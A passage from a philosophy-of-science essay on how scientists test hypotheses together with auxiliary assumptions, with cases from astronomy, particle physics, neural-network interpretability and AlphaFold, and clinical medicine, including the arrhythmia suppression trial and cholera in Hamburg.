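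The British astronomers also made an excuse. They set aside one set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, that agreed with the Newtonian figure, because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers had some evidence for this convenient excuse. They had noted a serious change of focus when they developed some of the plates at three o'clock the next morning, and for the analysis they had to know very precisely how the scale changed between the eclipse and comparison photographs. Mayo argues that Newton's many supporters would have attacked the excuse if they had found grounds to.

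A Bayesian can make some of the same argument, because the temperature readings are improbable if Anderson was right and so count against him by Bayes' rule. Mayo's claim that starting probabilities have nothing to do with it is also too strong. A claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable, like the diagnosis of a very rare disease after a positive result. Mayo allows probabilities for hypotheses in cases like this, where picking a patient is like drawing a card. But scientists rarely know how often excuses like Anderson's turn out to be right, so her advice to test the excuse itself is often more useful than estimating its probability.

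### Comparing specific alternatives

Elliott Sober also wanted to avoid starting probabilities, but he kept the likelihoods. He asked what the probability of Newton's theory would be if there were seven planets, and saw no objective way to answer. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), he therefore compared combinations of specific hypotheses and auxiliary assumptions by how probable each combination makes the evidence.

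In his example, a man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows whether the test kit came from a company in Madison or one in Middleton. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without. Their results give these probabilities of a positive test:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

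The positive result strongly favours tuberculosis whichever kit was used, with a likelihood ratio of about 499 for the Madison kit and 198 for the Middleton kit. But it is weak evidence about which kit was used. If Newman has tuberculosis, it favours Madison by a ratio of only 1.007, and if he does not, it favours Middleton by 2.5. Evidence can therefore strongly support a hypothesis while providing little support for an auxiliary assumption, even though both were needed to make the prediction. Sober offers this as a counterexample to the view that evidence must affect all jointly tested claims alike.

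Newman's result is also a tiny piece of evidence about the kits' accuracy. If the kit came from Madison and he turned out to be healthy, the company would revise its estimate of false positives from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001. If the company had tried the kit on only two people beforehand, his result would have mattered far more. Galileo was in a similar position when he saw moons around Jupiter. He had already used his telescope to read inscriptions on distant buildings and identify the flags of approaching ships, and he could check those observations by other means. His observations of Jupiter were therefore strong evidence of moons and little or no evidence about the telescope, although someone could still have asked whether a telescope that was reliable on Earth was also reliable at astronomical distances.

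Sober's method can only compare alternatives that someone has already formulated. Adams and Le Verrier compared Newton's theory with seven planets to Newton's theory with eight, and did not propose a new theory of gravity. They could use likelihoods to judge which combination fitted the observations better, but not to decide whether to look for a new planet or a new theory. The method is also hard to apply to vague alternatives such as "Newton's theory is false", which gives the orbit of Uranus no particular probability unless we decide how much weight to give each theory that might replace it.

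Sometimes likelihoods cannot separate the claims. Suppose someone measures a very large triangle and finds that its angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Space may be curved, or it may be flat while some force distorts every measuring instrument enough to produce the same result. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher of science who devised this example, called such forces universal. If the two explanations make the measurements equally probable, the evidence counts against the hypothesis that space is flat and there are no universal forces, but it does not favour either explanation over the other. Sober thinks such cases are rare in science.

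### Bootstrapping

In *Relevant Evidence* (1975), Clark Glymour began from the fact that scientists often say an experiment tests some hypotheses within a complex theory but not others. For example, observations of one planet can test Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, but not his law relating the sizes of different planets' orbits to the times they take to go round the Sun.

In Glymour's account, which he called bootstrapping, evidence tests a hypothesis when investigators can use it to calculate the quantities in the hypothesis. They may also use other parts of the theory, even the hypothesis itself. The calculated values must agree with the hypothesis, and it must have been possible for different evidence to give values that disagree with it.

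A sealed container of gas is a simple case. Under the gas law, pressure times volume, divided by temperature, equals a constant k, which no instrument measures directly. If the gas has a pressure of 100 kilopascals in a volume of 2 litres at 300 kelvin, assuming the law is true gives a k of 0.67. If someone then halves the volume at the same temperature, the law implies a pressure of 200 kilopascals. A reading of 200 confirms the law and a reading of 250 counts against it, even though the experimenter assumed the law to find k.

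Glymour applied this idea to the dispute between Copernicus, who held that the planets go round the Sun, and Ptolemy, who held that everything goes round the Earth. According to a review of Glymour's *Theory and Evidence*, he argued that the evidence supported Copernicus better even before the telescope. Both theories assumed that the planets had certain properties, but only the Copernican theory let astronomers calculate some of them, such as the relative sizes of the orbits, from observations.

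However, Glymour's definition also counts some irrelevant evidence as confirmation. For example, a theory might consist of two claims, that all ravens are black and that all ravens have souls. It follows that a raven is black if and only if it has a soul. Someone who sees a black raven can therefore use the theory to calculate that it has a soul, and would have calculated the opposite if the raven had been white. By Glymour's definition, the raven's colour seems to confirm that ravens have souls. Christensen (1983) used counterexamples to argue that bootstrapping does not explain why evidence is relevant to one hypothesis and not another.

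Żytkow recounts in *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* that Glymour revised his definition that year. But Christensen (1990) argued in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* that the revision failed and that any similar one would too. The raven example suggests that independent support is missing. Only the theory itself supports the link between colour and souls, whereas physicists can check the gas law on other gases and at other temperatures.

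### The search for the Higgs boson

The search for the Higgs boson depended on an unusually large number of auxiliary assumptions. The particle, which explains how other elementary particles get their mass, was the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. It breaks up almost at once, so physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had to infer its existence from the particles it leaves behind. Many ordinary collisions leave the same particles, so the physicists looked for a small excess over the number expected without a Higgs boson. Calculating that number required assumptions about the detectors, known physics and the methods of data analysis, and a mistake in any of these could create a false excess or hide a real one.

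Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, describe how physicists kept these assumptions from undermining the result. The physicists used the same detectors, methods and background physics to calculate what they should see with a Higgs boson and without one. To explain the excess without a new particle, a critic would therefore have had to replace one of the shared assumptions. Physicists had tested some of these thoroughly before the collider existed, and they could test others during the experiment because the detectors measure many things in more than one way.

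Investigators also tested how uncertain each assumption was. If they expect 1,000 ordinary events, for example, an excess of 100 is impressive when the expected number is accurate to within 10, but not when it could be off by 100. A roughly correct assumption can therefore still ruin a test if investigators overestimate its accuracy.

An earlier collider had ruled out a Standard Model Higgs boson lighter than about 114 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), roughly 120 times the mass of a proton, and indirect evidence suggested that it was lighter than 157 GeV. In December 2011, the two main detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, showed an excess of events at about 126 GeV, which could still have been a fluctuation. By July 2012, each detector had an excess of five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. Without a new particle, an excess that large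 would appear at a given mass only about once in three million tries. A fault in one detector could not have produced the excess in the other.

Mättig and Stöltzner surveyed particle physicists before and after the discovery. In 2011, respondents were split over whether the collider would find the Standard Model's Higgs boson. A few months after the announcement, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents still expected an alternative explanation of how particles get their mass. People who had started with quite different opinions had come to agree, as we would expect if the auxiliary assumptions were secure enough for the evidence to outweigh those opinions.

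The discovery left open the possibility that the new particle was one of several Higgs bosons, or that it differed slightly from the one in the Standard Model. Both possibilities predicted the excess, so physicists could not settle the question by checking the same assumptions again. They measured the particle's other properties instead.

### What has to go into the calculation

Each proposal requires the investigator to supply something about the auxiliary assumptions:

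| Proposal | What the investigator has to supply |
|---|---|
| Dorling | The probability of h and of a beforehand, and the likelihood of the result under each combination |
| Strevens | The probability of h and the probability of a if h is true |
| Mayo | A test for each suspected error that would very probably have detected it |
| Sober | A specific alternative to each claim, and the likelihood of the result under each combination |
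| Glymour | Other parts of the theory from which to calculate the quantities in h |

All of these require two things. The first is that someone has named the auxiliary assumptions. Astronomers could blame tidal friction only after somebody had thought of it. They could have assigned a probability to a catch-all assumption that nothing else was wrong, but they could not have tested it without saying what else might be wrong.

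The second is that each assumption has independent support, meaning evidence other than the result in dispute. The tuberculosis kits each had results from 2,000 earlier patients, and the collider's detectors had years of measurements of known particles. Without such evidence, the investigator can still fill in Dorling's or Strevens's formula, but the answer will mostly reflect the guesses put into it. Even philosophers who reject Bayesian methods accept the need to assess the assumptions. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Karl Popper's view that science advances through attempts to refute hypotheses, and argues that auxiliary assumptions can also be graded by how well they have stood up to testing.

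The grounds for an assumption do not have to show that it is exactly true. Dethier's *How to do things with theory* gives the example of measuring gravity with a pendulum. The rival theories of Newton and Christiaan Huygens implied different shapes for the Earth, and therefore different changes in gravity between the equator and the poles. Physicists could measure gravity by finding the length of a pendulum that takes one second per swing. This length is about a metre and varies by only about five millimetres between the equator and the poles.

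The usual formula for calculating gravity from a pendulum's length ignores the width of the swing, so it is never exactly right. A pendulum that swings 30 degrees to either side takes about 1.7 per cent longer than the formula implies, enough to hide the difference the physicists were looking for. At 5 degrees, the error is about 0.05 per cent. Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small. Dethier concludes that auxiliary assumptions are more like instruments than premises, and should be judged by whether they are reliable for the job. A Bayesian can get much the same result by replacing the false formula with the true claim that it is accurate to within 0.05 per cent for swings of 5 degrees or less. On either account, the physicists needed to know how accurate the formula was under the conditions of their experiment.

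## What changes when the mechanism is only partly known

Huygens could tell his experimenters to keep a pendulum's swings small because he knew wide swings would slow it down. He could also ignore the colour of the bob. People testing a system they understand less well still rely on auxiliary assumptions, but they may not know which conditions matter, or by how much.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when investigators can observe its behaviour but cannot adequately describe its mechanism. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity more exactly. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Which elements are relevant depends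 partly on the person. One mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

On this definition, a system can be opaque to one person and not to another, and it can stop being opaque. The HP-35's fault was opaque to Jacques Laporte until he worked out its cause. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because they involve more steps than any person could examine.

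By this definition, one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart proposes measuring it by how hard it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree is more useful for judging tests, because investigators who know half of a mechanism can rule out more explanations than those who know none of it.

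In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, with its particular data and hardware. When Laporte got stuck, he knew the HP-35's algorithm and could run the program himself, but he lacked structural transparency because he did not see how the two extra instructions produced the right answer.

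Someone who has all of a network's weights has run transparency, because they can repeat its calculations. They may also know the algorithm that trained the network, but Creel points out that the network learned a separate algorithm, which they may not know. Duede (2022) concludes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep neural networks lack both functional and structural transparency. Researchers have worked out the algorithms in parts of some networks, so his conclusion fits whole networks better than it fits every part.

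Knowing exactly how a network works would not settle whether its outputs are right about the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. Dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles has fairly little link uncertainty, even if nobody knows how it works. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has a lot, because there is little independent evidence of such a connection, and access to the network's weights would not provide any.

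When the hypothesis is about the network itself, there is a similar doubt about whether researchers' explanations match it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the leading techniques for explaining networks can disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong.

### The same logic with weaker means

Knowing only part of a mechanism seems to change how investigators can decide what to blame when a test fails, but not the logic of testing a hypothesis together with its assumptions. Their list of assumptions may be incomplete, and they may be unable to test each one separately. They also cannot say how probable the evidence is under explanations nobody has thought of.

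Duhem's argument applies to any group of claims that together imply a prediction, whatever the system is, but hypotheses about opaque systems often don't imply a definite prediction. "This chatbot is honest" does not imply any particular answer to a question unless we add assumptions about what the chatbot has learned and how it interprets the question. Even with those assumptions, the hypothesis may only make some answers more probable than others. By Bayes' rule, an answer that these claims make less probable then lowers the probability of the whole group without refuting it.

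When a mechanism is only partly known, a list of the factors that affect the system's behaviour may leave out one that matters. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, can classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Anyone who tested whether CLIP could recognise apples was assuming, probably without noticing, that writing in the picture would not matter. Researchers later found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

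People can overlook assumptions about well-understood systems too. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, observes that physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. The difference between these systems and partly understood ones is one of degree, but it can be large. Someone who knows how an HP-35 calculator works can rule out most conditions as irrelevant, because no part of the mechanism responds to the colour of the case or the day of the week. It is much harder to say what won't affect a neural network's output. Some networks that were supposed to recognise diseases in medical images learned to use the annotations in the margins.

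The difficulty of testing parts separately is clearest in climate models. A large model combines smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and its developers add local fixes, called kludges, that make the software work but have no theoretical justification. Creel discusses an argument by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg that this process makes the models opaque. If a model predicts the wrong temperature, its developers may not be able to trace the mistake to one part, because they have adjusted the parts to work together.

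Neural networks are in some ways easier to test than climate models, and much easier than patients or planets. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers can perform almost any experiment on a network and observe all its effects. They can run the same input again with a single activation changed. But they often don't know which of billions of numbers to change, or what the change would mean. Testers who can see only the outputs, because a company keeps the weights private, cannot do these experiments, so the claim that assumptions are hard to test separately is stronger for them than for the company.

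Unknown explanations also cause the trouble that Mayo pointed out in Dorling's method, because they affect the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Let R mean that one of the rivals people have thought of is true, and U that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Then:

P(E | not-H) = P(E | R) × P(R | not-H) + P(E | U) × P(U | not-H)

Nobody can calculate P(E | U), the probability of the evidence if the true explanation is unknown. How much this matters depends on how probable U is. Suppose H starts at 0.5 and makes the evidence certain, while the known rivals give the evidence a probability of only 0.01. If the known rivals start at 0.4 and unknown explanations at 0.1, the evidence raises H to somewhere between 0.83 and 0.99. If the known rivals start at 0.1 and unknown explanations at 0.4, the range is from 0.55 to more than 0.99. The same successful prediction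 may then be very strong evidence or almost none, and collecting more evidence of the same kind may not help if an unknown explanation predicts it equally well.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Mercury's orbit fits the pattern, since nobody had thought of general relativity when Le Verrier proposed the planet Vulcan to explain it. Scorzato makes the more general point that infinitely many models fit any set of data but make different predictions. Stanford's cases are more troubling because scientists came to believe the alternatives, whereas most of the models Scorzato describes are too contrived for anyone to believe.

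It is unclear whether the problem is worse for neural networks than for physics. Researchers know all of a network's arithmetic, so any explanation they have yet to find must describe what that arithmetic achieves. Nineteenth-century astronomers had no such limit on what gravity might be. But the range of possible descriptions is huge, and the field is young. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning roughly that its researchers do not yet share a settled framework. Boge has also warned that people may lack concepts for the features networks use. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent new concepts. That is true, but concepts invented later do not help someone who has to interpret a test now.

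### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual mechanisms

Investigators usually know only part of a mechanism. Philosophers of biology, including Carl Craver, distinguish several stages. A mechanism sketch is an incomplete account that leaves gaps or fills them with vague terms. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, and a how-actually account describes the ones that actually produce it.

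For the HP-35, a sketch might be that the calculator breaks x into pieces, processes them and combines the results. This is true as far as it goes, but "processes" covers a gap. A description of the calculator computing eˣ by adding up a power series would be a complete how-possibly account, but false. The how-actually account describes the stored logarithms and repeated subtractions. The amount of detail in an account therefore doesn't establish whether it is true.

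A mechanism sketch is useful in a joint test because its gaps show where there may be unlisted assumptions. A how-possibly account moves one explanation from the unknown group to the known one, so investigators can work out what it predicts. They need evidence against the other possibilities to turn it into a how-actually account.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a study in the online journal *Distill*, in which Chris Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found units that seemed to detect curves and followed their connections back to the input. Early units respond to simple contrasts at particular angles, later units combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those in turn. The circuit spans five layers and uses about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

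One rival explanation was that the units recognised a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers tested this by showing the units artificial curves, and the units responded whatever the curves' colour or filling. One researcher then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand according to the description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test in Mayo's sense. But on its own, the copy shows only that the described mechanism could detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this mechanism comes mainly from the connections the researchers traced in the original network.

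### Whether a good track record is enough

An obvious objection to this concern about mechanisms is that people have always relied on things they did not understand. Duede gives several examples. Astronomers used telescopes before anyone could fully explain how lenses magnify, scientists trusted mercury thermometers because the readings matched temperature closely, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. Doctors also prescribe drugs that did well in trials without always knowing how the drugs work.

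Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, and others have extended it to machine learning. On this view, people are justified in trusting a process that reliably gives correct results, even if they cannot follow its steps. They can judge its reliability by checking the software, testing it in varied conditions, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts.

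Perhaps the best example in favour is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, slowly and at great expense. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. In a 2020 contest, it did far better than its competitors at predicting structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which to derive AlphaFold's predictions, and nobody has extracted one from the network. Researchers still use the predicted structures, usually without first checking them in a laboratory.

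*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether an unchecked prediction of this kind can be scientific knowledge. It compares a track record alone to lottery odds. Knowing how often AlphaFold is right is not enough to know that it is right about a given protein, just as knowing that only one ticket in a million wins is not enough to know that your own ticket will lose. The paper nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, on the grounds that science can possess a principle that no human has access to.

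The lottery case, whatever it shows about knowledge, is not an objection to confirmation. If a system has correctly predicted the structures of 95 per cent of similar proteins, its prediction for a new protein makes the predicted structure much more probable than it was before. It is harder to decide which proteins count as similar. Laboratories cannot determine the structure of every protein, so the ones on which AlphaFold has been tested may differ from the rest in ways that affect its accuracy.

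Statisticians can state exactly what a track record supports. Suppose someone tests a network on N inputs drawn at random, none of which anyone used to train or choose the network. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the success rate in the test will differ from the true accuracy by d or more is at most

2e^(−2Nd²)

For 1,000 inputs and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 1.3 per cent. The calculation needs no information about the mechanism. But Grote and colleagues stress that such guarantees apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, so each kind of input must turn up as often as it did in the test.

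One network seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Suppose 95 per cent of the wolves in the test photographs are standing in snow and 95 per cent of the huskies are not. A network that detects only snow will then score 95 per cent, and a larger test of the same kind will confirm that figure more precisely. The network will still misclassify every husky photographed in snow. Its score is good evidence about photographs like those in the test but weak evidence about others.

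Duede argues that this problem is less severe for telescopes and thermometers, because a stable physical process connects them to what they measure. Mercury expands the same way each time it heats up, so once people have established the conditions under which a thermometer works, they can rely on it within those limits. A network's output depends on an algorithm whose limits nobody knows.

Like a thermometer, a network with fixed weights is a stable process, and its calculation can be repeated exactly. The more important difference is how easily people can generalise from the cases they have checked. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees is very probably right at 25. But a network can give different answers for two pictures that look identical to a person, and Scorzato notes that it may report more than 99 per cent confidence in the wrong answer. Testers therefore cannot assume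 that the network treats similar-looking inputs alike.

A track record alone can justify believing that a network is reliable if the network will meet only conditions like those in the test, although Duede concludes that it cannot. The mechanism may hardly matter if people can check each output independently. For example, drug researchers use AlphaFold's predicted structures to design molecules and then test the chosen ones in a laboratory. A molecule that works is useful whether or not the predicted structure was right. If it fails, however, Duhem's problem returns, because the fault may lie with the structure or with the way the researchers designed the molecule.

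### Whether safety requires knowledge of the whole mechanism

Safety often depends on what a system will do in untested conditions. Kästner and Crook argue that people therefore need to know how AI systems work as a whole, at least when mistakes could do serious harm. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. Explaining single outputs, for example by highlighting the part of an image that mattered most, does not help enough with new inputs. Highlighting the label on the apple would show that CLIP had used it, but not why, or when it would do so again. In their view, researchers can anticipate such behaviour only by finding out what a network's parts do and how they work together.

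Kästner and Crook do not think this requires explaining every weight, of which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. They expect researchers to look for larger patterns, many of which recur within a network or across networks. They also accept that the work takes a lot of time and resources, may not be worthwhile when little is at stake, and will not predict exactly how a system will behave in society.

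In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that tracing behaviour to specific neurons and circuits is a good route to safety. Researchers have tried this for over a decade, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think modern networks may be too complex to explain this way. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in a network's activations and use them to monitor and control it. Kästner and Crook count the search for such patterns as mechanistic interpretability, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt also applies to any attempt to explain a whole network, whatever the method. Barez and colleagues list the question of when safety requires mechanistic understanding among the field's open problems.

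Kästner and Crook's examples support a more modest conclusion than theirs. Researchers could predict CLIP's mistakes after finding one kind of unit, and the curve-detecting circuit is a small part of InceptionV1. In both cases, knowing one part was enough to answer a particular question. Knowing the whole matters more for a claim such as "nothing in this network will cause a dangerous failure", since the failure could come from any unexamined part. Even knowing the whole may not be enough, as the HP-35's designer found when Fred Terman tried the prototype.

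## What medicine learned about evidence of mechanism

Doctors have always had to judge treatments without fully knowing how the body works. In the early 1990s, the evidence-based medicine movement urged them to rely less on reasoning about how a treatment ought to work and more on clinical studies, which compare how patients fare with and without it. Its supporters rank kinds of evidence. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 ranking puts reviews of randomised trials at the top and "mechanism-based reasoning" in the lowest of its five levels. One ranking used for teaching in New York even put laboratory and animal research below opinions.

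Some philosophers thought this undervalued mechanisms. They and their critics have since argued about what knowing a mechanism adds once investigators have studied the outcomes.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on evidence of both correlation and mechanism. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the thesis in its current form. To establish that one thing causes another, investigators normally need to establish that the two remain correlated after allowing for other factors that might explain the correlation. They also need to establish that a mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

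In Williamson's sense, investigators have established a claim when they are confident enough of it to use it as evidence for other claims, and confident that later findings will not overturn it. This is a much higher standard than confirmation. To establish that one thing causes another, they normally need to know that a mechanism exists, but not its details. The exceptions include causes that are absences. If a doctor's failure to give a drug causes a blood clot, no mechanism links the missing drug to the clot.

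The argument for the thesis is that each kind of evidence is weak where the other is strong. A correlation can have many explanations. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice, for example, have risen together for unrelated reasons. Often a third factor, called a confounder, affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick 2011) describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with 3,437 who did not. The women who took hormones seemed less likely to die of every cause except cancer. But researchers found that the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones are very unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. In a randomised trial published in 2002, women who took hormones were more likely to die of heart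 disease, strokes and breast cancer.

Random assignment breaks the link between a treatment and the kind of person who chooses it. But as Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, the groups in a small trial may differ by chance, and patients who can tell which treatment they are getting may respond to that knowledge.

They also discuss a randomised trial whose result hardly anyone believes. In July 2000, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 people who had been hospital patients between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the other, years before the prayer. Differences at least that large would occur by chance only 4 per cent of the time for fevers and 1 per cent for hospital stays. Suppose we give prayer a one in a billion chance of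 being able to change the past, and the result is a hundred times more probable if it can. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to about one in ten million. Our knowledge of mechanisms justifies such a low starting probability.

Reasoning from a mechanism has a different weakness, which is that investigators may have missed part of the mechanism. Exercise burns calories, which should make people lose weight, but it may also make them hungrier. Philosophers call it masking when one mechanism hides or reverses the effect of another. Howick mentions a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. A clinical study avoids this problem because it measures the combined effect of all the pathways, including unknown ones.

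### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors with many premature heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

Investigators at 27 clinical centres began a trial of three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in June 1987. They planned to include 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether any of them suppressed the premature beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that they had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989 and had suppressed the beats in 1,727.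 They randomly assigned only these 1,727 to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on those drugs were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). In the drug group, 432 patients had taken encainide and 323 had taken flecainide.

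| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early as well, again because of excess deaths.

The prediction that the drugs would save lives had assumed that they would suppress the premature beats, that the beats contributed to the deaths, and that the drugs would do nothing else equally dangerous. The investigators had largely ruled out a problem with the first assumption by admitting only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the beats. If the beats had merely been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the number of deaths. The excess deaths therefore indicated that the last assumption was wrong and the drugs were doing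 harm in some other way.

A smaller study could easily have missed this. In a pilot study described in the trial database CDEK, investigators divided 502 patients among encainide, flecainide, two other drugs and a placebo, and followed them for a year. At the later trial's death rates, a group of 100 patients on either encainide or flecainide would have had about eight deaths, compared with three or four in a placebo group of the same size. That difference could well be due to chance.

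When the investigators published their final results, they still did not know how the drugs had killed people. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle, and later work suggested that in muscle short of blood, the slowed signal may circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Experiments on dogs described in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* fit this account, because flecainide disturbed the heartbeat at concentrations about twenty times lower in dogs whose hearts were short of blood at the time than in dogs with healed damage. The trial's data fit it too. According to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after the type of heart attack that more often leaves living muscle short of blood, but only by 1.7 after the other type.

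### Cholera in Hamburg

People have sometimes doubted outcome evidence too much because nobody had shown the mechanism behind it. In 1892, Hamburg had a serious outbreak of cholera, while the neighbouring city of Altona had almost no cases, even though it was further down the Elbe and the river carried Hamburg's sewage to it. Because of that sewage, Altona filtered its water slowly through sand, whereas Hamburg did not filter its water at all.

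The comparison strongly suggested that filtering prevented cholera, but many people did not accept this, including Max von Pettenkofer, an opponent of the bacteriologist Robert Koch. Two cities can differ in many ways besides their water. Koch had isolated the cholera bacterium in 1884 and thought the sand was removing it. He tested this by having bacteria counted before and after filtration, and the results supported his explanation. Clarke and colleagues report that his view then became generally accepted, and that the German government acted on it.

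The counts showed only that sand removed bacteria. Without the comparison between the cities, they could not have established that fewer people fell ill as a result. But they made it much harder to attribute Altona's lower rate of illness to something else.

### Evidence of a mechanism without knowing what it is

Howick, who works in evidence-based medicine, draws the opposite lesson from such cases. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Howick points out that many mothers and babies would have lived if those doctors had not waited for a mechanism. Williamson's definition of "establish" allows a partial answer. Doctors can adopt a precaution that takes little effort, such as washing hands, before anyone has established that it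 works.

Howick also lists treatments that doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and general anaesthesia is still not well understood. He adds that good trials have overturned mechanistic reasoning, as the arrhythmia trial did. The reasoning about hormone replacement therapy agreed with the early studies, since oestrogen seemed to lower blood fats and reduce clotting, and each kind of poor evidence made the other look better. Howick thinks the prayer trial's own faults are reason enough to reject it. Deaths, the main outcome, were about equally common in the two groups, and it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen the other outcomes in advance.

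The philosopher Phyllis Illari answers the aspirin example by saying that the thesis calls for evidence of two things, not two methods of getting evidence. A clinical trial that is large and careful enough to make chance, bias and confounding implausible is evidence that some mechanism links the drug to the outcome, even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. A century of pain relief is good evidence that aspirin has some mechanism. Clarke and colleagues accept this, although they think single trials are rarely good enough.

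Howick was not persuaded. He could not see how to infer a mechanism from a trial's result without assuming that every effect has one, in which case the evidence about outcomes was already sufficient. He seems right that Illari's reading makes the thesis much less demanding, since it is now compatible with the use of aspirin but no longer requires laboratory research. There is still reason to count laboratory evidence when it exists, because it can make rival explanations of a correlation more or less probable, and a hierarchy that ignores it discards useful evidence.

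Howick would not ignore evidence of mechanism either. One of his examples is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Doctors knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres, that it is generally safe and that a wider airway makes breathing easier. He thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe, and he questions the ethics of the trial that later confirmed it. Doctors understood the arrhythmia drugs less completely. They had established that the drugs suppressed premature beats, but not what else the drugs did to a damaged heart.

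### The extrapolator's circle

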